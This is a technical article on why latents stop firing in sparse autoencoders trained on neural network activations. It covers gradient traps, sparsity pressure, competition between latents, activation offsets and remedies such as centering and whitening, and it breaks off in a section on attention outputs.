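# Causes of dead latents in sparse autoencoder training

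## What a dead latent is and why it stays dead

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the activations of a larger network into parts that a person can interpret. A language model, for example, turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers at every layer, and a single entry of that vector rarely stands for anything recognisable. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model encodes more concepts than the vector has dimensions by using overlapping directions, one for each concept. An SAE learns a list of directions, usually many more than the vector has dimensions, and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of only a few of them.

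Each unit of the SAE's hidden layer is a latent. It has an encoder vector, which detects a direction in the input, and a decoder vector, which adds a direction to the reconstruction. When training goes well, a latent fires on one identifiable thing. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes a latent that fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, found in an SAE trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

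A dead latent is one that has not fired on any input over a stated window, often 10 million tokens. It takes up memory and compute but adds nothing to the reconstruction. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) calculate that if 70% of a 32,000-latent SAE is dead, it can represent at most 9,600 concepts. The surviving latents may then have to cover several concepts each, which brings back the overlap that the SAE was supposed to remove.

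### The equations and the main variants

For an input vector $x$, the SAE computes three things for each latent $i$:

$$a_i = w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i, \qquad z_i = \sigma(a_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the latent's encoder vector, $d_i$ its decoder vector, $c_i$ its own bias, $b$ a bias shared by all latents, and $a_i$ the pre-activation. The sparsifying function $\sigma$ sets most pre-activations to zero, and a latent fires when its $z_i$ is above zero. The sum $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $x - \hat{x}$ is the residual error. Training adjusts all the vectors and biases to make this error small. The variants differ mainly in how they keep the number of firing latents low.

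**ReLU with an L1 penalty.** The ReLU function passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The loss is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. What designers want to hold down is L0, the average number of latents that fire per input. But a count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, so gradient descent cannot work on it and the sum of activations takes its place. This substitute has a loophole. The SAE could shrink every $z_i$ and lengthen every $d_i$ to match, which would lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Designers close it by fixing the decoder vectors at unit length or, as Templeton and colleagues did, by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder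 vector.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the sparsity penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input and zeroes the rest, so the loss is only the reconstruction error and $k$ sets L0 directly. Their code also applies a ReLU, but this made no visible difference to training because the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive.

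**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. The function has no usable derivative at the threshold, so training uses an approximate gradient there.

### The zero-gradient trap

Gradient descent changes a parameter only if the loss has a nonzero gradient with respect to it. Write $r$ for the residual error. On one input, a latent in a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty gets these gradients:

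$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = -2 z_i\, r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (\lambda - 2\, r \cdot d_i)\, \sigma'(a_i)\, (x - b)$$

The gradient on the latent's own bias $c_i$ is the same as the one on $w_i$ without the final factor. The slope $\sigma'(a_i)$ is one when the latent fires and zero otherwise. For a silent latent, $z_i$ and $\sigma'(a_i)$ are both zero, so all its gradients are zero. The same is true in a TopK SAE, where $\lambda$ is zero and the slope is one only for the $k$ latents it keeps.

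The factor $(\lambda - 2\, r \cdot d_i)$ is negative when the decoder vector points along the residual error strongly enough to outweigh the penalty, which means that more of this latent would lower the loss. For a dead latent, this factor can be strongly negative on thousands of inputs. But it is multiplied by a slope of zero each time, so the latent gets no gradient from these inputs even though it would help.

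A latent learns only from inputs on which it fires, even if that is just one in a thousand. If it fires on none, its weights stay the same, apart from any movement the optimizer carries over from earlier steps. It can then fire again only if something outside it changes, and what has to change depends on why it isn't firing.

Suppose a TopK SAE has three latents, two-dimensional inputs, $k = 1$ and all biases at zero. The table lists each latent's pre-activations on three inputs.

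| Input | A, encoder (1, 0) | B, encoder (0, 1) | C, encoder (−1, 0) | Latent that fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | −3 | A |
| (2, 1.5) | 2 | 1.5 | −2 | A |
| (4, 0.5) | 4 | 0.5 | −4 | A |

If these are the only inputs, B and C are both dead. B is dead-by-TopK because its pre-activation is always positive but never the largest. C is dead-by-ReLU because its pre-activation is negative on all three inputs. In a plain ReLU SAE, C would still be dead, but B would fire on every input.

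Suppose training now halves A's encoder vector to (0.5, 0). A's pre-activations fall to 1.5, 1 and 2, and B fires on the second input. C still doesn't fire, because its pre-activations stay negative however far A shrinks. A change in the shared bias can make C fire. If the encoder vectors keep their original values and $b$ moves from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the second input reaches the encoder as (−1, 0.5), C's pre-activation becomes 1, and C fires. Training can move $b$ this way because $b$ gets its gradient from the reconstruction and from the live latents.

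Simon and colleagues tested this division by training TopK SAEs on synthetic activations with a large constant offset, some with the shared bias trained as usual and some with it frozen. The dead-by-TopK latents revived within about 200,000 steps in both cases. The number of dead-by-ReLU latents fell slowly when the bias could move, but they stayed dead for all 2 million steps when it was frozen.

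This kind of recovery isn't possible in every SAE. In the design that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder reads $x$ directly and the shared bias is added only at the reconstruction. If a latent's pre-activation is negative on every input, gradients can't revive it, because its own parameters receive no gradient and updates to other parameters don't change its pre-activation.

Researchers have therefore built methods to revive dead latents that don't rely on the ordinary loss alone. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point toward inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Ghost gradients, from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), add a loss term that trains only the dead latents to match the residual error. This term replaces the ReLU with an exponential function so that the slope is never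 zero. AuxK, from Gao and colleagues, adds a small auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the residual error.

### How long a silence counts as death

No one can run an SAE on every possible input, so "never fires" always means "did not fire in this sample", and the samples vary widely. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens at the end of training. Gao and colleagues adopted that threshold and typically used it during training as well, to decide which latents AuxK should act on. Ghost gradients started after a latent had gone only 2 million tokens without firing. Simon and colleagues flagged a latent during training after 256,000 examples without firing, and computed their reported death rates on 100,000 held-out examples. Barez and colleagues instead suggest using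 a rate, so that a latent may count as dead if it fires on fewer than 0.01% of inputs.

These choices can change whether the same latent counts as dead. If a latent fires independently on each input with probability $p$, the chance that it never fires in $N$ inputs is about $e^{-pN}$. A healthy but very specific latent that fires on average once in a million tokens has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of looking dead over 10 million tokens, 14% over 2 million, 77% over 256,000 and 90% over 100,000. The 0.01% rule counts it as dead by definition. Real firings also cluster, because a document about a rare subject mentions it many times, so long gaps are more likely than the formula implies.

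A short window is more likely to misclassify working latents as dead in a wider SAE. Simon and colleagues mostly used 8,192 latents with 64 firing per input, so the average latent fires about 780 times in 100,000 examples. They also confirmed that the measured death rate levels off at around that many examples in language, vision and biology. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues had about 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 firing per token. Its average latent fires less than once in 110,000 tokens, so the shorter window would have misclassified a large share of its working latents as dead. Death rates from SAEs of very different widths are comparable only if the window grew with the width.

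Even with a long window, some latents counted as dead still fire very rarely. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with known true directions and counted dead latents over a window of 1 million samples. Some TopK variants had more dead latents when L0 was low, even with an auxiliary loss to revive them. These latents did still fire, but at intervals far longer than the window. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret this as a sign that training had settled into a poor local minimum. Such latents are not strictly in the zero-gradient trap, because they receive some gradient each time they fire. The same is true of the cluster of very rarely firing latents that Anthropic discussed in February 2024.

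### How many latents die

In early work on large language models, the share of dead latents seemed to grow with the size of the SAE. In April 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training under their then-current L1 recipe, without resampling or ghost gradients. A month later, Templeton and colleagues applied that recipe at larger widths and found about 2% dead in an SAE with 1 million latents, 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million. The largest SAE was about eight times as wide as the 4-million-latent one but had only a little over four times as many live latents, about 12 million.

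Gao and colleagues reported in June 2024 that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures. That figure comes from an SAE with 2 million latents trained on GPT-2. When they used AuxK and started each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector, only 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, a much larger model. Because the two SAEs differ, comparing these figures doesn't isolate the effect of the countermeasures, but the 7% figure shows that a very wide SAE can keep most of its latents alive.

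More recent results suggest that width only partly explains dead latents. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a death rate of about 20% for standard ReLU SAEs with only about 4,000 latents. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same architecture, settings and auxiliary loss on different networks. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Within a single protein model, ESM3, the rate fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Simon and colleagues attribute the differences to the networks' activations.

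The zero-gradient trap explains why a latent stays dead. There are three main explanations for how it became dead. One is that sparsity pressure and competition from other latents push pre-activations down during training until some latents no longer fire on any input. Another is that the geometry of the activations leaves many latents dead at initialization. The third is that the optimizer, together with shifts in the SAE or its inputs during training, causes active latents to stop firing.

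## The view that sparsity pressure and competition kill latents

On this view, training silences a latent when its contribution to the reconstruction is too small to outweigh the L1 penalty on its activations or its overlap with what other latents already explain.

### The push on an active latent

Take a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and unit-length decoder vectors. Raising the activation $z_i$ slightly adds to the penalty and removes the same amount of $d_i$ from the residual error $r$, which gives

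$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \lambda - 2\, r \cdot d_i$$

The product $r \cdot d_i$ measures how much of the latent's direction the reconstruction still lacks. Gradient descent raises the activation when this product is above $\lambda/2$ and lowers the activation when the product is below $\lambda/2$.

A made-up example with two latents illustrates this. The input is a unit vector $u$, all biases are zero, and latent 1 has $u$ as its decoder vector. If latent 1 fires alone with activation $z_1$, the residual error is $(1 - z_1)u$, and the gradient reaches zero at $z_1 = 1 - \lambda/2$. The penalty therefore leaves an error of length $\lambda/2$ along $u$.

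Now add latent 2, which barely fires and whose decoder vector $d_2$ has cosine similarity $c$ with $u$. The leftover error has a component along $d_2$, so $r \cdot d_2 = c\lambda/2$, and the gradient on latent 2's activation is $\lambda(1 - c)$. This is positive for any $c$ below one, so gradient descent lowers latent 2's activation. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $c = 0.8$, the gradient is 0.02.

If latent 2 fires more strongly and latent 1 has adjusted to it, the gradient becomes $\lambda(1 - c) + 2(1 - c^2)z_2$, which is 0.092 at $z_2 = 0.1$. The gradient shrinks as $z_2$ falls but never drops below 0.02, so training reduces the activation all the way to zero. Without the penalty, only the second term remains, so $z_2$ would still fall, but the gradient would shrink toward zero along with it.

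Training changes a latent's activation by updating the encoder. If the gradient on the activation is $g$, a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the latent's bias by $\eta g$ and subtracts $\eta g (x - b)$ from its encoder vector. On the same input, the pre-activation falls by $\eta g (1 + \lVert x - b \rVert^2)$. The change to the encoder vector also lowers the pre-activation on similar inputs, and the lower bias reduces it on every input. The latent first stops firing on inputs where it fired weakly. Those inputs then provide no gradient, including any that might have pushed the latent back up later. Once the latent stops firing on all inputs, it is in the zero-gradient trap.

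The decoder vector can prevent this by turning toward the residual error on the inputs where the latent fires. If $r \cdot d_i$ rises above $\lambda/2$ soon enough, the latent survives. But the decoder's gradient is proportional to $z_i$, so when a latent fires weakly, its decoder vector turns slowly, while $\lambda$ stays the same.

A latent is even worse off if its decoder vector doesn't match what its encoder vector detects. It then fires on inputs whose residual error has little to do with $d_i$, so its output only adds to the error, and the gradient is about $\lambda + 2z_i$. Nearly every latent starts this way when the two vectors are initialized randomly and independently, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

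### Latents that never found a useful direction

Early evidence for this view came from latents that fired too rarely to be useful. Bricken and colleagues found that most latents in their widest SAEs belonged to a cluster that fired extremely rarely and had no obvious interpretation. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work and found about 60% of his latents in such a cluster. The encoder vectors in his cluster were nearly identical, and their shared direction was the same across random seeds, but the decoder vectors looked random.

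The inputs to these SAEs were the activations of individual neurons in a transformer. The latents in the cluster had almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active across the dataset. Working latents had similar weights on those neurons but also large weights on others. In February 2024, Anthropic's researchers hypothesized that the latents in the cluster "never found a useful decoder direction". In their account, every time such a latent fired, the gradient pushed its activation down, and its weights on the informative neurons shrank toward zero.

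The shared direction arises because the encoder's input is $x - b$, in which a weakly active neuron is a nearly constant entry. Each downward step changes the encoder vector in proportion to $x - b$, so the changes along these entries accumulate across inputs. The resulting weights have the opposite sign to the constants and act as an extra negative bias. Latents that began with different encoder vectors end up with nearly the same one.

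Anthropic's researchers concluded that the L1 penalty was killing latents before those latents learned a direction worth encoding. The encoder pattern is good evidence of repeated downward pushes, and latents that had learned nothing would be expected to have random-looking decoders. But neither observation shows that the penalty was the main source of the pushes, because overlap with other latents produces a gradient of the same sign. Since these latents still fire occasionally, one hunch is that they are still dying and that longer training would stop them from firing at all.

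### What happens when sparsity tightens

Simon and colleagues tested the penalty more directly, on activations from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They used mean-centering, which subtracts the average activation before encoding, so that no latents were dead at the start. They then trained ReLU SAEs with four L1 coefficients. Higher coefficients killed more latents, and at a coefficient of 0.1 about 80% were dead.

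The penalty can therefore kill most of the latents in an SAE that starts out healthy. It is less clear whether ordinary penalties do so, because 0.1 was the top of a range that began at 0.0001. That value also means little outside this experiment, because the penalty competes with $r \cdot d_i$, which grows with the size of the activations. It isn't comparable, for example, with the default of 5 that Anthropic used on rescaled activations.

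In a TopK SAE there is no penalty to raise, but a smaller $k$ leaves fewer places for latents to compete for. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, varied L0 and the number of latents at several sites in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Some of their SAEs read the output of an attention layer, which moves information between tokens. Others read the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. With 32,768 latents, these percentages were dead:

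| Site | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 6.7% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.12% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 0.26% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

At layer 15 of the residual stream, quadrupling L0 nearly eliminated dead latents. The exact death rates are less certain than the trend. In separate runs on the layer 15 attention output, Wang and colleagues found only about 19% of latents dead at L0 = 80, lower than the table's figure for L0 = 128, but the death rate again fell steadily as L0 rose.

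Wider SAEs usually had more dead latents. In the layer 15 residual stream at L0 = 32, the share of dead latents rose from 27% with 16,384 latents to 61% with 65,536. This fits the competition explanation, since more latents were competing for the same number of activations. But the ratio of L0 to the number of latents can't be the whole explanation. Doubling both leaves the ratio unchanged, yet the share of dead latents at this site fell from 27% to 8% after one doubling and to 0.4% after a second.

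The number of dead latents also depends on where in the model the activations come from. The residual stream at layer 23 had almost no dead latents even at L0 = 32, although its effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry the variation, is close to that of layer 15. Attention outputs have a lower effective rank and many more dead latents in every setting. Wang and colleagues do not settle what causes the link between low effective rank and dead latents, but they name competition between latents as one possibility.

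Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar effect of low L0 in SynthSAEBench, where an average of 34 true directions are active on each input. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45. Dead latents became more common at an L0 of 15 in BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the sparsity limit across a whole batch of inputs, and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, which also train nested groups of latents to reconstruct the input on their own. As described earlier, these latents still fired at long intervals, so competition may have made them fire rarely rather than never.

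### Death without a penalty, and a penalty without death

Latents can die without an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs without one, and up to 90% of the latents died when no countermeasures were used. If sparsity pressure killed them, it must have done so through competition for places among the top k activations.

In the two-latent example with $\lambda = 0$, an overlapping latent fades without quite reaching zero. That fading may be enough to kill a latent in a TopK SAE, because it becomes dead-by-TopK as soon as it falls out of the top $k$ on every input.

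Competition can also push latents' pre-activations below zero. Simon and colleagues saw this in TopK SAEs trained without mean-centering on activations with a large mean, which creates strong competition from the start. The latents most aligned with the mean first grew to reproduce it and then shrank. This let other latents into the top $k$, but the same downward adjustments made some live latents' pre-activations negative. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of latents dead-by-TopK fell by 79 percentage points during this phase, while the share dead-by-ReLU rose by 76. The total hardly changed, but many latents were now dead-by-ReLU, a state that is much harder to leave. Simon and colleagues add that gradually lowering $k$ during training can kill latents that started out alive, as raising the L1 coefficient does.

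There is also evidence that training with an L1 penalty can leave few latents dead. Anthropic's April 2024 L1 recipe, which had a death rate of under 1%, used tied initialization, meaning it started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and then trained the two separately. It also raised $\lambda$ linearly from zero over the first 5% of training, or 10,000 steps in a typical run of 200,000.

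Both choices make sense given the gradients above. Tied initialization makes a latent fire at first on inputs that contain its decoder direction, and a small $\lambda$ gives the decoder vector time to improve before the penalty reaches full strength. But Anthropic's researchers also made several other changes. They believed the most important was letting the decoder vectors vary in length and weighting the penalty accordingly. They said they hadn't tested every decision separately, so we can't attribute the low death rate to either choice alone. The low rate also didn't hold in Templeton and colleagues' wider SAEs.

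Other researchers have had similar results by raising the penalty gradually. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no trouble with dead latents in their L1 SAEs as long as they raised $\lambda$ gradually, in their case over the first third of training. These SAEs covered the same range of L0 as the BatchTopK SAEs and had no auxiliary loss. Gao and colleagues likewise raised the L1 coefficient over the first 5% of training in their ReLU SAEs on GPT-4. Their baselines generally had few dead latents, about as many as their TopK SAEs or fewer. In these experiments, replacing the L1 penalty with a hard limit on the number of firing latents didn't reduce the number of dead latents.

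However, a gradual start doesn't always prevent dead latents. The standard ReLU SAEs in *Aligned Training* also had one, which lasted 5,000 of roughly 24,000 steps, and about 20% of their latents still died.

### When the encoder and decoder disagree

If mismatched latents die because they fire on inputs that their decoder vectors can't help reconstruct, then matching each latent's encoder and decoder vectors should keep more latents alive. Gao and colleagues tested this in their TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and attributed most of the reduction in dead latents to the combination of tied initialization and AuxK. With either or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally declined. These SAEs had no L1 penalty, so a better match between encoder and decoder helps even when competition is the only sparsity pressure.

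*Aligned Training* goes further and keeps the two vectors matched throughout training. It defines a latent's alignment score as the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. In the simplest case, with one latent, one input and no biases or penalty, perfect reconstruction requires a score of one. In existing SAEs trained on three language models, the scores form two groups, with many latents near one and a substantial fraction near zero. A latent with a score near zero detects a direction almost unrelated to the one it writes to the reconstruction.

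The method fixes every latent's score at one. It trains a free vector for each latent, adds the multiple of the decoder vector that makes the score one, and uses the sum as the encoder vector. If an input contains an amount $s$ of a latent's decoder vector, that part of the input adds exactly $s$ to the latent's pre-activation. In SAEs with about 4,000 latents on the language models Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, the method reduced the share of dead latents to near zero without resampling or an auxiliary loss. It also reduced latent death in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents.

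These experiments kept the sparsity pressure in place. One used a penalty that gets closer to a direct count of firing latents as training goes on. About 27% of latents were dead with this penalty alone, and almost none were once the alignment constraint was added. At these settings, sparsity pressure seems to have killed latents mainly when the encoder and decoder were not constrained to stay aligned.

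*Aligned Training* intervenes on the mismatch, which gives stronger evidence than low alignment scores alone would, because a mismatch can be a result of dying as well as a cause. In Anthropic's account of the rarely firing cluster, for example, repeated downward pushes turned the encoder vectors toward a shared direction while the decoder vectors stayed random. *Aligned Training* applies its constraint throughout training, however, so its results can't separate the effect of a mismatch present at initialization from that of one that develops later.

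Keeping latents alive isn't enough to make a good SAE. Weight tying, a stricter constraint, keeps the encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder throughout training. In the *Aligned Training* experiments, it also reduced dead latents but made reconstructions worse. Matching Pursuit SAEs have no separate encoder. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one whose decoder vector best matches the remaining error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found no dead latents in these SAEs at any setting, and the reconstructions were the best of any design they tested, but the latents matched the true directions poorly.

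## The view that latents are dead before training begins

Training can push a latent's activation down only if the latent fires. Simon and colleagues argue that in many networks most latents never fire, because the activations have a large average that a randomly initialized encoder can't handle. They found most latents already dead before the first training step, although they had expected large averages to do harm gradually, by distorting the gradients.

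### A constant shift and a varying signal

At initialization the biases are usually zero, so a latent's pre-activation is just $w_i \cdot x$. If $\mu$ is the average activation vector, this splits into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part is a shift that is the same for every input, and the second is a signal that depends on the input.

Simon and colleagues give an example in which one dimension of the activations is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of +0.01 on the large dimension shifts a latent's pre-activation by +10, and a weight of −0.01 shifts it by −10. The signal from the other dimensions has a standard deviation of only about 1, so the pre-activation is always positive in the first case and always negative in the second. Only latents with almost no weight on the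 large dimension respond to the content of the input.

In a TopK SAE, the latents with the largest shifts take the $k$ places on every input, so latents with moderate shifts are dead-by-TopK even if their shifts are positive.

How many latents die depends on the size of the shifts relative to the signals. Simon and colleagues measure this with outlier severity:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert s \rVert}$$

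Here $s$ is the vector of standard deviations, one for each dimension. Whether the offset sits in one dimension or many makes no difference. For example, one dimension with a mean of 1,000 gives about the same $\gamma$ as ten dimensions with a mean of 316 each.

### From outlier severity to a death rate

Suppose the encoder vectors are random unit vectors in $D$ dimensions. The dot product of such a vector with any fixed vector $v$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert v \rVert / \sqrt{D}$. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{D}$ across latents. By a similar argument, a latent's signal has a standard deviation of about $\lVert s \rVert / \sqrt{D}$ across inputs.

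A latent with a shift of $-t$ is dead-by-ReLU if its signal never exceeds $t$. Among $N$ inputs, the expected number on which it does is $N[1 - \Phi(t\sqrt{D}/\lVert s \rVert)]$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Simon and colleagues place the cutoff where this number equals one:

$$t^* = C\,\frac{\lVert s \rVert}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26. The share of latents with a shift below $-t^*$ is then

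$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The dimension $D$ cancels, so the formula applies to networks of any width. The sample size also matters little, because $C$ rises only from 3.72 to 4.75 as the sample grows from 10,000 to 1 million inputs.

For a TopK SAE with $n$ latents, the bar is higher than zero. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts decide nearly every contest, so the bar stays close to the value that only $k$ of the $n$ shifts exceed. That value is $t_k \lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{D}$, with $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$. A latent survives if its signal lifts it over this bar at least once, which gives

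$$P(\text{dead-by-TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the formulas predict these death rates at initialization:

| γ | Pre-activation never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| No upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column includes the latents whose pre-activations are always negative. As $\gamma$ grows, $C/\gamma$ approaches zero and the signal no longer affects whether a latent fires. Random encoder vectors are equally likely to point toward the mean or away from it, so half the latents end up dead-by-ReLU. In a TopK SAE, only the $k$ latents with the largest shifts stay alive, and the dead share approaches $1 - k/n$.

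### How well the formulas hold up

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic activations, where they could set $\gamma$ by adding a constant to one dimension. The share of dead latents at initialization rose steadily with $\gamma$. The dead-by-ReLU rates closely matched their formula, and the TopK formula became accurate above a $\gamma$ of about 3. Shrinking the variation while keeping the mean fixed gave the same curves, which confirms that the share of dead latents depends on the ratio of the two.

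They then measured 454 model-layer combinations from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK. A rank correlation shows only that the two rise together, but some individual layers also match the predicted rate. AlphaFold3's activations and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of latents start out dead in both.

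These correlations depend on rescaling every token's activation vector to the same length, which Simon and colleagues did before computing $\gamma$. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B is −0.61, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The rescaling is reasonable because a vector's length doesn't affect which latents fire, but a few very long vectors can inflate the standard deviations and hide a large offset. Length has no effect on firing because it multiplies all of a token's pre-activations by the same factor.

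The dead-by-ReLU formula predicts too many deaths when the activations have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal a typical latent receives over 100,000 inputs is about 8 standard deviations, while the formula assumes 4.3. The formula therefore predicts that a latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations is dead, but a few extreme inputs make it fire. In some layers of ESM3 and the related model ESM2-650M, dead-by-ReLU rates were 5–15% lower than predicted.

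### Removing the mean

High-$\gamma$ layers might share another property that kills latents. Mean-centering tests for this because it removes the shift without changing the signal. Initializing the shared bias $b$ to $\mu$ makes the pre-activation $w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$. Simon and colleagues tried this in TopK SAEs with no auxiliary loss. On ESM3, 83% of latents were dead at initialization without centering, and almost none were with it. On AlphaFold3, centering reduced the share from 98% to less than 5%.

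Centering also helped JumpReLU SAEs, in which latents don't compete for a fixed number of active slots. After 100,000 training steps, it had reduced the share of dead latents from 63% to zero on the vision model DINOv2-L and from 68% to zero on Stable Diffusion 3.5. On AlphaFold3, the centered JumpReLU SAE also had no dead latents, but its L0 was above 640 when the target was 64, and it is easy to keep latents alive without sparsity.

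The number of latents dead at initialization depends on which center the SAE subtracts. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens have such large activations that they pull the arithmetic mean far from a typical token's activation. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, is much less sensitive to such tokens. The table gives the percentage of latents dead at initialization for one layer of each of these four models.

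| Model | No centering | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B (vision) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (vision) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT (language) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (language) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four cases, subtracting the arithmetic mean left more latents dead than subtracting nothing. It gave typical tokens a new shared offset, which killed latents as any other offset would. This is further evidence for the mechanism, since the number of dead latents rises when the center moves away from typical tokens and falls when it moves toward them.

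Some researchers centered activations before they had this explanation. The SAEs in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) started with the shared bias at the geometric median and finished training with no dead latents. They also used AuxK and encoder vectors parallel to the decoder vectors, so centering may not be the reason.

In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a way to correct each latent separately. They use sample data to set each latent's initial bias so that, in an SAE with $m$ latents, each fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs. With 1 million latents, for example, each fires on 1% of inputs at the start. A latent with a large negative shift gets a bias that offsets it. The researchers wrote that they "think this initialization is important for avoiding dead features", but they hadn't extensively ablated their choices. Their recipe also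 included a small penalty on latents that don't fire, which they found extremely helpful against dead latents.

A more recent result shows how many latents can die without these biases, though it isn't a controlled test. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders without bias terms. These relatives of SAEs predict the outputs of a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. With JumpReLU and Anthropic's penalty on silent latents, 41.2% of latents were dead, compared with about 3% in TopK versions that used an AuxK-style loss. They also found that many JumpReLU latents died if L0 fell too quickly during training, so the missing biases may not be the main reason.

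### When a few directions carry most of the variation

In Simon and colleagues' full results, subtracting the average (centering) did not eliminate dead latents on Evo1, a model of DNA sequences. Centering lowered the initial death rate from 96% to 73%, and about 58% of latents were still dead after training. All the latents that remained dead after centering were dead-by-TopK. In their plain-language summary for the ICML 2026 conference, however, they write that centering eliminates dead latents in every model they tested.

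The formulas above assume that every latent's signal varies by about the same amount, but Evo1's activations violate this assumption. Of their 4,096 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, 4 contain 99% of the variance. The pre-activations of latents aligned with those 4 directions vary widely, while those of other latents barely vary.

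Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the variation lies along one direction and that an input contains an amount $q$ of it. Each latent's pre-activation is then $q$ times its weight on that direction. The $k$ latents with the largest positive weights fire when $q$ is positive, and the $k$ with the most negative weights fire when $q$ is negative. With $k = 64$, at most 128 latents ever fire, no matter how many the SAE has.

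Simon and colleagues tested this explanation with whitening, which rotates the activations onto their principal components and rescales each one to the same variance. On Evo1, whitening reduced the initial death rate from 73% to zero. They also equalized the variances in small steps, and the death rate fell with each step. Rescaling the original dimensions to equal variance reduced the rate only to 49%, because the correlations between dimensions remained.

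A low effective rank is a rough warning sign of the problem. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, so variance spread evenly over 100 directions gives an effective rank of 100. For Evo1 it is about 3. In the first layers of four other models, where the effective rank was below 1.5% of the number of dimensions, 21–26% of latents were dead after centering and none after whitening. But in the first layer of DINOv2-L, where the effective rank was 1.3% of the number of dimensions, only 2.3% were dead after centering, so effective rank alone doesn't predict how many latents die.

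### Attention outputs and Active Subspace Initialization

Wang and colleagues found a much milder concentration in language models. The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for residual streams and MLP outputs. They computed effective rank from singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations rather than variances. This makes the spread look more even, so their percentages aren't comparable with those of Simon and colleagues. In a public set of SAEs covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the sites with lower effective rank had more dead latents.

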